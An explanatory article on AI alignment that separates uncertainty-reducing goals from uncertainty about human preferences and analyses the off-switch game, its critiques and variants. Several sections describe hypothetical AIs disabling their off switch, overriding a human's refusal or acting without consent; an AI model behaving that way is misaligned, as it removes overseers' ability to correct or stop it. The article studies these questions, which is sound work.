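# Reducing uncertainty as an AI's goal and uncertainty about human objectives: two ideas in AI alignment that are easily confused

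## What are the two ideas, and how do they get confused?

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Its proposals use uncertainty in two different ways. Some designers give an AI the goal of minimising its uncertainty. They score it by how well it predicts what it observes, by how much it learns, or by free energy, the quantity that agents minimise in a framework called active inference. Other designers give an AI the goal of serving people but leave it unsure what those people want, so that it has a reason to ask, to wait and to let a person stop it. The best-known advocate of this second approach is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Both groups write about beliefs, information and learning, so readers can easily assume that one kind of system has the properties of the other.

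### Not knowing the facts and not knowing what someone wants

Suppose a household assistant is clearing an attic and finds a box of old letters. It may not know whether damp has ruined them, who wrote them, or when the next rubbish collection is. These are cases of world uncertainty, which means not knowing what state the world is in, how it works or what will happen next. The assistant may also not know whether its owner wants the letters thrown away. Reading every page might not settle that, so the assistant could know exactly what is in the box and still destroy the thing its owner values most in the house.

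What the owner wants is also a fact, and the assistant could treat it as one more thing to find out. But damp affects what will happen if the assistant acts, while the owner's wishes affect whether that outcome counts as good. An AI has objective uncertainty when its goal is to serve people and it doesn't know what they want. A sales system that studies a customer's tastes only to sell more has world uncertainty about the customer but no objective uncertainty.

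For decades, AI research took only world uncertainty seriously. According to Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022), researchers in the 1980s accepted that a machine cannot be sure of the current state of the world or the effects of its actions, but still assumed that it knows its objective perfectly. That assumption suits chess but not a program that recommends medical treatments, because patients, families, doctors and insurers want different things and the program does not initially know what those things are.

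### Beliefs, bits and expected utility

An agent that cannot see everything holds a belief, which in this literature means a probability distribution, or a list of possibilities with probabilities that add up to one. After each new observation, the agent updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of the possibilities that made the observation likely.

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. For a belief $b$ that gives probability $p_i$ to possibility $i$, it is

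$$H(b) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin about to land has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since anyone betting on heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has zero, which means certainty.

Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is for someone, which entropy does not measure. Expected utility is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the assistant thinks it 80% likely that the owner wants the letters gone. Throwing them away is worth +10 to her if she does and −200 if she does not, and leaving them alone is worth 0. Throwing them away then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −32. The assistant can also ask first and do what she answers, though the interruption lowers utility by 1. Asking has an expected utility of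 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 7, so it is the best option.

When the assistant asks, it defers to the owner on a decision it could have made alone. This deference extends to the decision whether to switch the assistant off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows in a simple model that a robot has reason to preserve its off switch if it is unsure how useful its action would be and treats the human's choice as evidence.

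The assistant asked because asking served the owner, so asking was an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues only because it helps with something else. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Russell makes the same distinction about self-preservation in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*. Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots a separate law requiring them to protect their own existence. Russell calls such a law strictly unnecessary, because a machine whose only purpose is to realise human preferences already has a reason to stay in working order, as long as that helps people.

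### The distinction in two lines

Let $b$ be the agent's present belief and $b'$ its belief after it has acted and seen what follows. Let $w$ stand for the state of the world and $\theta$ (theta) for what the human wants. An agent with an uncertainty-minimising goal chooses the action or plan $a$ by

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[H(b') \mid a\big]$$

and an agent that serves a human under objective uncertainty chooses it by

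$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{(w,\theta)\sim b}\big[U(a, w, \theta)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average weighted by probability. In the upper line, the score is the entropy itself, which the agent can lower by observing the world or by changing it so that there is less to be unsure about. In the lower line, the score is $U$, how well things go for the human. Uncertainty enters only through the belief $b$ over which the agent averages, and no term rewards the agent for being more or less uncertain.

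In the attic example, the two agents act differently. The assistant's 80% belief about the owner's wish has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. Suppose it also finds it equally likely that the postmark on the top envelope reads 1961 or 1962, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If it has time for one inquiry, the entropy-minimising agent looks at the postmark. The serving agent asks the owner, and places no value on the postmark unless the year bears on what she wants. Now suppose the assistant is 99.9% sure that she wants the box gone. Throwing it away has an expected utility of 9.79, against 8.99 for asking first, so the serving agent throws it away without asking, even though some uncertainty remains.

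Some agents are rewarded for reducing uncertainty, mostly in robotics. Ordinary planning problems reward an agent for the state of the world. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) describes planning in which the reward can also depend on the agent's belief about that state, for example through entropy. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) covers tasks whose goal is to reduce uncertainty about something the agent cannot observe directly, and the reward is the negative of a measure of uncertainty. Planners also commonly combine the two kinds of reward. *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (2022), a study of robots handling jointed objects, surveys earlier methods, including planners that add an entropy term to an ordinary task reward, with a weight that the designer sets.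 At weight zero, the robot gathers information only when the task calls for it. As the weight grows, the robot sacrifices more of its task performance to gain information.

The lower line is the core of an assistance game, a model in which a human and a robot share the human's payoff, which only the human knows at the start. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) writes this payoff as $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ is the human's action, $a^R$ is the robot's action, and $\theta$ is a parameter that the human knows and the robot must infer from the human's actions. A rival could also learn from the human's signals, so learning from them does not by itself make the robot an assistant. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) distinguishes assistance games from other games in which one party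 sends signals and another interprets them by the receiver's aim, which is to try to maximise the sender's utility.

Uncertainty about the objective changes an agent's behaviour only when evidence about theta can still arrive. If the owner of the letters has gone for good and left no trace of her wishes, the assistant can average over theta once. It is then equivalent to a machine with a fixed objective that rates throwing the box away at −32. Russell makes this point generally, and concludes that his model differs from the standard one mainly because information about preferences flows from people to machines while the machines are running.

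### Russell's principles and Quanta's paraphrase

Russell proposed three principles for beneficial machines in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and restated them in the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that "the machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". The second is that the machine is "initially uncertain about what those preferences are". The third is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Only the first principle states a goal, while the other two describe the machine's initial knowledge and its source of evidence.

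A 2020 Quanta Magazine article on Russell's work printed the three principles in full and, just above them, summed up the approach in one sentence. In the first half of that sentence, machines should seek to satisfy human preferences, which is Russell's position, but in the second half "their only goal should be to learn more about what our preferences are".

That clause changes theta from an input to the score into the thing the machine is scored on knowing. The machine now minimises the expected entropy of its belief about theta, and $U$ is no longer part of its objective. An assistant built this way asks the owner about the letters, records her answer and stops, because keeping the box and throwing it away now score the same. It also has no reason to weigh the trouble a question causes her against the usefulness of the answer, so nothing in its objective discourages it from waking her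 at three in the morning to ask. Such a machine might do other things to people in order to learn about them, which is a separate problem.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) contains a useful thought experiment. Someone writes down a utility function, seals it in an envelope and tells the AI to maximise whatever function is inside. The AI has a reason to find out what the function is, but its instruction is to maximise it. Under the Quanta clause, its whole instruction would be to read what is in the envelope.

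The magazine correctly describes the off-switch game, in which a robot consults its owner because doing so raises the owner's expected payoff. But it later describes Russell's approach as one in which AI systems "aim to reduce their own uncertainty about human preferences". The phrase appears in a paraphrase of remarks by Yoshua Bengio, the deep-learning researcher, so the wording may be his or the magazine's.

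Milder versions of the confusion appear elsewhere. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing Russell in the podcast episode *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (Preposterous Universe), warned that he was oversimplifying and then described a plan to teach AIs to learn from us what we want. His summary includes learning what we want but omits acting on it. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a critique of several alignment methods, says that the agent in an assistance game "acts to resolve that uncertainty through interaction" and that Russell's method builds uncertainty about values into the agent's objective function. Both descriptions can be read correctly, since such agents do often ask questions and theta does appear inside $U$. But someone used to the robotics literature could just as easily take them to mean that the agent's score is its uncertainty.

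Russell does not expect the learning to finish. In Pocketmags' *AI and uncertainty*, a magazine interview, he recalls realising that an AI's uncertainty about human objectives "is permanent". In October 2026 he called building machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of another interview. A machine whose only goal was to learn human preferences could therefore never fully succeed, but one that serves those preferences can do useful work while it is still learning, as the assistant does when it leaves the box where it is.

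An assistant should update on its owner's answers, so it is the opposite mistake to suppose that it tries to stay uncertain. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes assistance as depending on "maintaining uncertainty rather than assuming that the objective is already fixed". This is sound advice for a designer, who should avoid giving the machine a fixed objective and treating the matter as closed, but it would be wrong as an account of the machine's goal. Some proposals do deliberately ask for high uncertainty. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) would have an AI respect certain moral constraints and stay as uncertain about the remaining moral questions as those constraints allow, which makes entropy part of the specification again, but as something to maximize rather than minimize.

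### Three things called curiosity

The word "curiosity" invites the same mix-up. In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, one commenter agreed that an AI should stay uncertain about the true meaning of its objective, and then separated three things that others had been treating as one:

- curiosity about what one's true values are;
- curiosity as a final value, which an agent satisfies for its own sake;
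- curiosity as a tool, which an agent has because its plans depend on things it does not know.

An agent that maximises expected $U$ can inquire about theta, which is curiosity about its true values, and about the world, which is curiosity as a tool. If curiosity is a final value, gaining knowledge itself counts towards the score.

Another participant objected that curiosity helps alignment, since an AI rescuing someone from a burning house needs to be curious enough to consider every option. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answered that curiosity affects whether the rescue succeeds, but he was worried about whether the AI is trying to rescue anyone at all. He did not want an AI that feels torn between saving him and finding out how people behave when they are on fire. He thought a curiosity drive was probably essential early in training, because agents without one learn poorly in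 complex environments. He also thought it hurts alignment, because the AI may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value. He found it plausible that developers could switch the drive off once the AI is intelligent enough to seek information as a means to its other goals. The objector feared that such an AI would stop updating its decisions when circumstances changed. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs an inborn drive to protect its queen, when AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, manages without one. The comparison shows that an agent can learn a useful habit without valuing it for its own sake. Whether developers could remove a drive from a trained system without damage is a separate empirical question, on which Byrnes offered a judgement but no experiment.

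Nate Soares says he regularly meets a similar confusion among economists and technologists. In *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he separates curiosity as something people enjoy for its own sake, curiosity as a drive that evolution produced, and the behaviours that help anyone figure out the world. He argues that an effective AI will need the behaviours, but that this doesn't imply it will have the other two. In If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky write that, in place of the feeling, an AI could estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and weigh that against the resources needed to get it. The calculation about the letters, where asking was worth 7 and not asking was worth 0, was a small example of this.

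In animals, it is harder to tell whether information is sought as a means or as an end. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, distinguish information that improves a present decision from information that has no immediate use but may become useful later. Curiosity leads humans and other animals to collect the second kind. Evolution may have made curiosity feel like an end in itself because it so often served other goals. A designer writing an objective function has to choose whether to make gaining information a means or an end.

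Some proposals expect the goal of reducing uncertainty to bring the benefits of uncertainty about human objectives. *Curiosity as a solution to AGI alignment*, a LessWrong post, suggests making curiosity an AI's objective, in the hope that a curious system would discover the importance of empathy and cooperation through its dealings with people. It might well discover that people value these things, but that would reduce its uncertainty about people without changing what it is scored on. One reader replied that such an AI could also be curious about what happens when it pokes us. Ostrander, an independent researcher posting on the same forum, proposes that a language model prefer outputs that add the least uncertainty to a conversation, and expects such a model to hedge where it should and so remain correctable. The argument rests on analogies, such as pedestrians sorting themselves into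 lanes at a crossing, and it concerns how a system fails when its training data are poor.

Readers who learn that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to keep its off switch may also assume that this applies to any AI with uncertain beliefs. But a weather model that gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow has no such reason, because someone trying to unplug it provides no evidence about whether it will rain.

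## How does uncertainty about human objectives lead an AI to defer, and when does it not?

A person who stops an assistant from acting on her behalf probably expects the action to be bad for her, so stopping it gives the assistant useful evidence, whereas unplugging a weather model gives the model none. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell built the off-switch game around this difference to study whether a machine with a goal must resist its off switch. The worry is that a machine needs to be running to achieve almost anything or, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

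### The three moves

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and one proposed action, such as booking an expensive hotel for the human. The action is worth some amount $U$ to her. She knows $U$ but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once without giving the human a say, which yields $U$;
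- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- wait, which means announcing the action and letting her decide. This yields $U$ if she lets the robot go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.

As in any assistance game, both players receive the human's payoff. The robot gets nothing extra for staying on, obeying or becoming less uncertain, so it can prefer to wait only because it expects waiting to be better for the human.

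The game treats disabling the off switch the same as tidying the kitchen unasked, because in both cases the robot acts without giving the human a say. The paper mentions that the robot could be penalized for disabling the switch, but leaves this out to keep the model simple. When a robot in the game "does not wait", that can therefore mean sabotage or ordinary initiative.

### Why waiting pays when the human makes no mistakes

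Suppose the human is rational, which here means that she lets the robot go ahead exactly when $U$ is zero or more. Waiting then yields $U$ when the action is good for her and 0 when it is bad. In every possible case, this is at least as much as acting would yield, and at least as much as switching off. The same must therefore hold on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

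The gap between the two sides is the robot's incentive to wait, which the authors write as $\Delta$ (delta). It works out as

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\Pr(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0],\;\; \Pr(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\big\}$$

The left-hand term is the benefit the robot would expect to give up by switching itself off, and the right-hand term is the harm it would expect to cause by acting without asking. Waiting avoids both, so its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller term. If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, both terms are above zero and waiting is strictly best.

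Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −20, so waiting yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. Waiting therefore yields 6 more than acting, which is the expected harm the human prevents (0.3 × 20).

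Even a small doubt can make the robot wait. If it is 99% sure of the +10, it expects 9.7 from acting and 9.9 from waiting, so it still waits, though it has little to gain. If it is completely certain, the two options tie, and any chance of human error is enough to make it act alone. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot with no doubt has reason to wait only if the human is perfectly rational.

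### Why the uncertainty matters only if someone can resolve it

Russell and his co-authors describe their proof as exactly analogous to a known theorem, that free information never has negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sketches the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent can choose an option $f$ now, or first observe some piece of evidence $E$ at no cost and then choose. Good showed that

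$$\sum_E p(E)\,\max_f\, \mathbb{E}[f \mid E] \;\ge\; \max_f\, \mathbb{E}[f]$$

On the right, the agent picks the option that looks best now, while on the left it picks the option that looks best after each possible observation, and averages over the observations. Looking first cannot be worse on average, because the agent could ignore what it saw and do what it would have done without looking. In the off-switch game, the observation is the human's decision. The robot only needs to know whether $U$ is positive or negative, and it learns this from the decision.

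If nobody can answer, as when the owner of the letters left no trace of her wishes, the uncertainty makes no difference. In the worked example, a robot that cannot consult anyone compares an average of +1 with 0 and acts, just as it would if it were certain that the action was worth +1. Similarly, in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, an agent that can never learn more about its reward function can replace all the reward functions it considers possible with their average without changing its best behaviour.

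An off switch changes this only if the person pressing it is responding to $U$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth $U$. The value of waiting is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)]\,\mathbb{E}[U] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U),\,U)$$

where the covariance measures how far approval goes along with the action being good. Suppose the human in the example ignores the proposal and lets the robot go ahead on a random 70% of occasions. The covariance is zero, and waiting yields 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, which is less than the robot gets by acting. A rational human also lets it go ahead 70% of the time, but on the right occasions, and the covariance adds another 6.3. A robot that regarded its owner's hand on the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, would have no reason to wait for her, however unsure it was about her wishes.

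### Humans who make mistakes

Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting now yields

$$0.7 \times (1-e) \times 10 \;-\; 0.3 \times e \times 20 \;=\; 7 - 13e$$

If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5.7, and if she errs three times in ten, it is worth 3.1. Acting is still worth 1, so the robot waits only while her error rate $e$ is below 6/13, or about 0.46. If she answers at random, waiting is worth 0.5, so the robot acts without waiting for her.

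The limit, 0.46 in the example, depends on how evenly balanced the robot's belief is. Let $G$ be the expected benefit of the action (7 in the example) and $L$ its expected harm (6). The robot waits only if the human's error rate is below $\min(G, L)/(G + L)$, which never exceeds one half and falls quickly as the robot becomes confident. If the robot is 99% sure of the +10, then $G$ is 9.9 and $L$ is 0.2, and it waits only for someone who errs less than 2% of the time. If the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers to people who make fewer mistakes than it expects to make on its own.

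Russell and his co-authors analyzed imperfect humans only when the robot's belief about $U$ is bell-shaped and the human's mistakes follow a particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed both restrictions. It models an error-prone human as a perfectly rational player whose utility function is sometimes reversed at random, so that she then pursues the worse outcome. The robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case.

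The value of waiting depends on how reliably the human approves good actions and how reliably she stops bad ones. In the example, waiting for a human who approves everything yields 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by consulting her. Waiting for a cautious human who stops every harmful action, but also 30% of the good ones, yields 4.9.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who make mistakes are not trying to minimise their own utility. That is true, but when there are only two options, the wrong choice is also the worst one, so modelling mistakes as utility minimisation does not affect the numbers. Their more serious objection is that the robot in the 2017 version never learns anything about the human's preferences.

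In the original model, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The probability of approval is $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how erratic the human is. With $\beta$ at 10, she wrongly stops the +10 action about 27% of the time but lets the −20 action through only about 12% of the time, and waiting is worth about 4.4. For a bell-shaped belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the incentive to wait is

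$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is how steeply approval rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The positive term is the covariance again, and the negative term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

A robot should not always defer to a human. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong with its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that their point concerns the child's limited ability to reason and would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

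A robot with too much doubt is less useful because it waits for the human when acting would be better. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −20, and the human errs one time in ten when deciding whether to allow it. Acting is worth 9.7 on average and waiting only 8.9, but a robot built to believe that the chance of +10 is 70% would wait anyway. Too little doubt can lead to a much larger loss. If the chance is really 70% and the robot believes it is 99%, it will act rather than wait for a human who errs 5% of the time. Acting yields 1 on average, when waiting would have yielded 6.35.

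"The Off-Switch Game" finds the same trade-off in a model of a robot sold to customers with varied tastes, each of whom gives it a noisy hint of what she wants. The robot is most valuable when its uncertainty is what Bayes' rule warrants, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers its value, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from.

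The game ends after one decision, and the human's answer is the robot's only source of information. Russell and his co-authors acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

### Learning from choices, and the price of a question

In the original game, the robot's belief about $U$ is given. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot form it from evidence. The human first sends a message listing choices she has made between pairs of options. In their example, she is perfecting a risotto, and her message includes a preference for 6.5 units of butter over 3.5. From such comparisons, the robot estimates how much she would like any other recipe and how far off that estimate might be. It then proposes a new recipe, and can cook it at once, stick with her old one or let her choose. She chooses with some random error,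 which matters most when she likes the two recipes almost equally.

The results match the original ones, with one point stated more sharply. If the human sometimes errs, deferring is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty.

| | The robot is certain what the human wants | The robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The human never errs | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is best |
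| The human sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | It depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the human errs |

The paper also uses 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, to compare four ways of estimating the human's tastes. One method produced only a single best guess for each option, as an ordinary neural network does. A robot using it never deferred, which follows from an earlier proof in the paper. The other three methods tracked the uncertainty with different degrees of accuracy, and robots using them behaved much alike. A rough estimate of the uncertainty worked nearly as well as an accurate one, which is useful because exact calculation is often too slow.

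They conclude that a robot that does not track its uncertainty risks disabling its off switch. They reach this conclusion by counting every failure to defer as disabling the switch. In the risotto example, such a robot would cook the new recipe without asking, which is presumptuous but does not disable the switch.

Answering questions also takes people's time. In the worked example, if the burden of answering is 2, waiting for a perfectly rational human is worth 5 instead of 7, and the robot still asks. If the burden is more than 6, the robot acts without her. A robot with no uncertainty will not ask if answering is any burden at all, even when the human never errs, because her answer cannot improve the result. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value their off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. But if answering is a burden, a robot that ignored it would ask more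 often than is good for them.

### Deferring only to a convincing refusal

Neth gives two reasons why the off-switch game does not guarantee deference. One is that the human's signal may be misleading, because the robot may mishear or the human may lie or deceive herself about what she wants. In his example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only half a unit more. If her answer is wrong with probability $e$, asking is worth 40.5 − 41$e$, so Rob books without asking once $e$ exceeds about 1.2%.

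Rob satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem, so more information can never make him worse off on average. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that he will defer, because deferring also makes Alice's answer binding. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. Rob starts out 90% sure that she would like the hotel, and if she refuses, he still sees about a 16% chance that she would. Booking still has an expected value of about 2.8, because the possible benefit is so much larger than the possible harm. Rob would therefore book the hotel despite her refusal if her answer were not binding.

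Throughout the game, waiting beats acting exactly when the robot, having heard the human refuse, would expect the action to do more harm than good. The robot therefore lets the human overrule it only when her refusal would have persuaded it not to act anyway. Her control depends on the robot finding her judgement informative.

One can argue that a good assistant should behave this way, because if Rob is right about Alice and she often misspeaks, following her refusals would make her worse off. Neth accepts this for a robot with a sensible starting belief, but points out that the off-switch game was meant to help designers who cannot write down what people want. Those designers may find it just as hard to write down a sensible probability for each thing that people might want. If they get the probabilities wrong, the robot will ignore refusals it should obey, as in the example above where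 it was 99% sure and should have been 70% sure. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own model, which assumes that the human and the robot both know the robot's starting belief.

Neth also considers the reply that an AI would still defer nearly all the time. He answers that a single failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and borrows Russell's example of an AI whose plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. The game is somewhat reassuring here, because a larger possible harm raises $L$, which makes the robot willing to wait for less reliable people. But this holds only if the robot gives that harm a realistic probability.

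*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025), by the three researchers who introduced the signalling game, replies to Neth. On misleading signals, it says that the model already includes human error. On lying, it proves that honesty is the human's best policy, because the robot is trying to maximise her payoff. This rules out one motive for lying, but not mishearing or self-deception, and it assumes that she trusts the robot to be on her side. The paper also gives an exception. If she knows that she is about to choose wrongly, she would do better to send a message that steers the robot towards the choice she is going to make anyway. It suggests that deception could also arise when several people and several AIs are involved.

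### Agents that would rather not know

Neth's other reason is that an AI might not value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some theories of rational choice drop the first assumption and give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that follows such a theory may refuse free information because it gives extra weight to the possibility that the evidence will mislead it. Agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones can also prefer not to know. Many people are cautious in these ways, so designers may want to build AIs that are too.

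The second assumption is hard to meet. Exact Bayesian updating is at least as hard as famously difficult problems such as finding a travelling salesperson's best route, so real systems can only approximate it. A sufficiently capable AI would also know that its updating might go wrong. According to Neth, if an agent thinks there is any chance it will update incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should turn down free information.

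The signalling-game reply to Neth distinguishes how an AI learns from what it learns. An AI can use ordinary Bayesian methods to learn that a person is cautious, or that her preferences are imprecise, without being cautious or imprecise itself. This is a good answer if designers are content to build expected-utility maximisers, but it gives no guarantee for the other kinds of agent that Neth has in mind. On approximate updating, the reply cites simulations in which robots that approximated Bayes' rule still deferred. These results are compatible with Neth's claim that failures must exist, because they suggest only that failures need not be common. The reply acknowledges that how an AI should go on updating in a changing world is an open question.

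### When the AI knows something the human does not

The analysis so far assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each player see only part of the situation. The AI may then do best by acting without consulting the human, even if she is perfectly rational and answering takes her no time or effort.

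In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works on version 1.0 or modern code that works on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

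| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. The human knows her version but not the type of code. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, which yields 0. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. With modern code, she refuses on version 1.0, which yields 0, and agrees on version 2.0, which yields +5. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can achieve without talking to each other.

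When the AI has legacy code, it bypasses the human because her refusal would not persuade it to stop. She refuses when she is on version 1.0, where legacy code works, so her refusal would be evidence in favor of the action.

The payoffs in this example are common knowledge, so the AI knows what the human wants. It is uncertain only about which version she has, which is uncertainty about the world, not about her objectives, but it still waits when the code is modern. An AI with a shared payoff defers when the human knows something relevant that it doesn't, whether about her computer or her tastes. Russell and his co-authors similarly noted in a footnote that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked some key fact that she had.

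Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, it can always defer without loss, even if neither of them knows the full situation. The original game is a special case of this. If instead the human knows nothing relevant that the AI doesn't, the AI never needs to defer.

The obvious remedy is for the AI to report what it has seen. In the file example, one word is enough to tell the human which code the AI has. She can then allow the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, which yields (3 + 5)/4 = 2, so the AI does best by always waiting. The paper proves that this works whenever the AI can pass on everything it has observed. But a full report may be impossible if the AI has seen far more than a person could take in, and partial reports can lead the AI to defer less. The paper gives cases in which allowing the AI a single extra message changes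 its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has code of type A or type B. If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI always to wait, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run type A at once and wait only with type B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of labour, which here involves less waiting.

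These plans depend partly on the human drawing inferences from the AI's behaviour. In the file example, if the AI waits, she can infer that the code must be modern. People may not reason this way, so Garber and colleagues also studied a human who ignores what the AI's waiting implies. The surprising results still hold. In the file example, this human would make the same choices, and the AI would still run legacy code without asking.

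Although the AI bypasses the human only when doing so raises her expected payoff, the paper argues that this can still be a problem, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. She might, for example, want the final say over what runs on her computer, even if that is less efficient. An AI that maximised the payoffs in the table would give no weight to that wish. The paper leaves open how often such situations arise in practice. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* concedes that differences between the two players' beliefs undermine both the original guarantee and its own, and leaves the problem to future work.

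### Preferences that do not fit on one scale

All these models use a single number to represent how good an outcome is for the human. The December 2025 paper argues that people often judge by several standards at once and have no fixed way of trading them off. Their preferences are then incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options, neither is better than the other, but the two are not equally good either.

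Suppose an action scores +10 by one of a person's standards and −20 by another. If she gives the first standard a weight of $w$ and the second a weight of $1-w$, the action is worth 30$w$ − 20 to her, which is positive only if $w$ is above two thirds. If her weighting varies around two thirds, she will approve the action on some days and reject it on others. She isn't making a mistake, but a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will take her inconsistent answers as a sign that she is unreliable. Her choices provably look like those of an error-prone human, and they look noisiest where her standards conflict most. Deferring to her is then never the best choice for a robot that is certain of her utility.

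This matters for current AI systems because developers often train language models on the judgements of people who must say which of two answers is better and can't say that the two are incomparable. The paper proposes letting people report that options are incomparable, and having the AI learn several utility functions instead of one. If the human is rational, deferring is then never dominated, meaning that no other move is better by her standards. This guarantee is weaker than the original. Where her standards conflict, acting alone may not be dominated either, and the theory does not settle what the AI should do. The paper predicts that such an AI will defer more often in practice, because several utility functions are harder to learn than one and it will stay more uncertain.

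For shutdown itself, they do not rely on uncertainty alone. They consider giving the AI a bonus for obeying a shutdown command, but if the AI has enough other tasks, their combined value can exceed any finite bonus. An infinite bonus also fails, because every plan that included it would have the same infinite value and the AI could no longer tell good work from bad. They therefore have the AI compare plans first by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and consider the task only to break ties. Such an AI would shut down on command even if it were certain that the human was making a mistake. They have not yet worked out how to build this ranking into a real system.

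## What does it mean to build an AI that minimises surprise or free energy?

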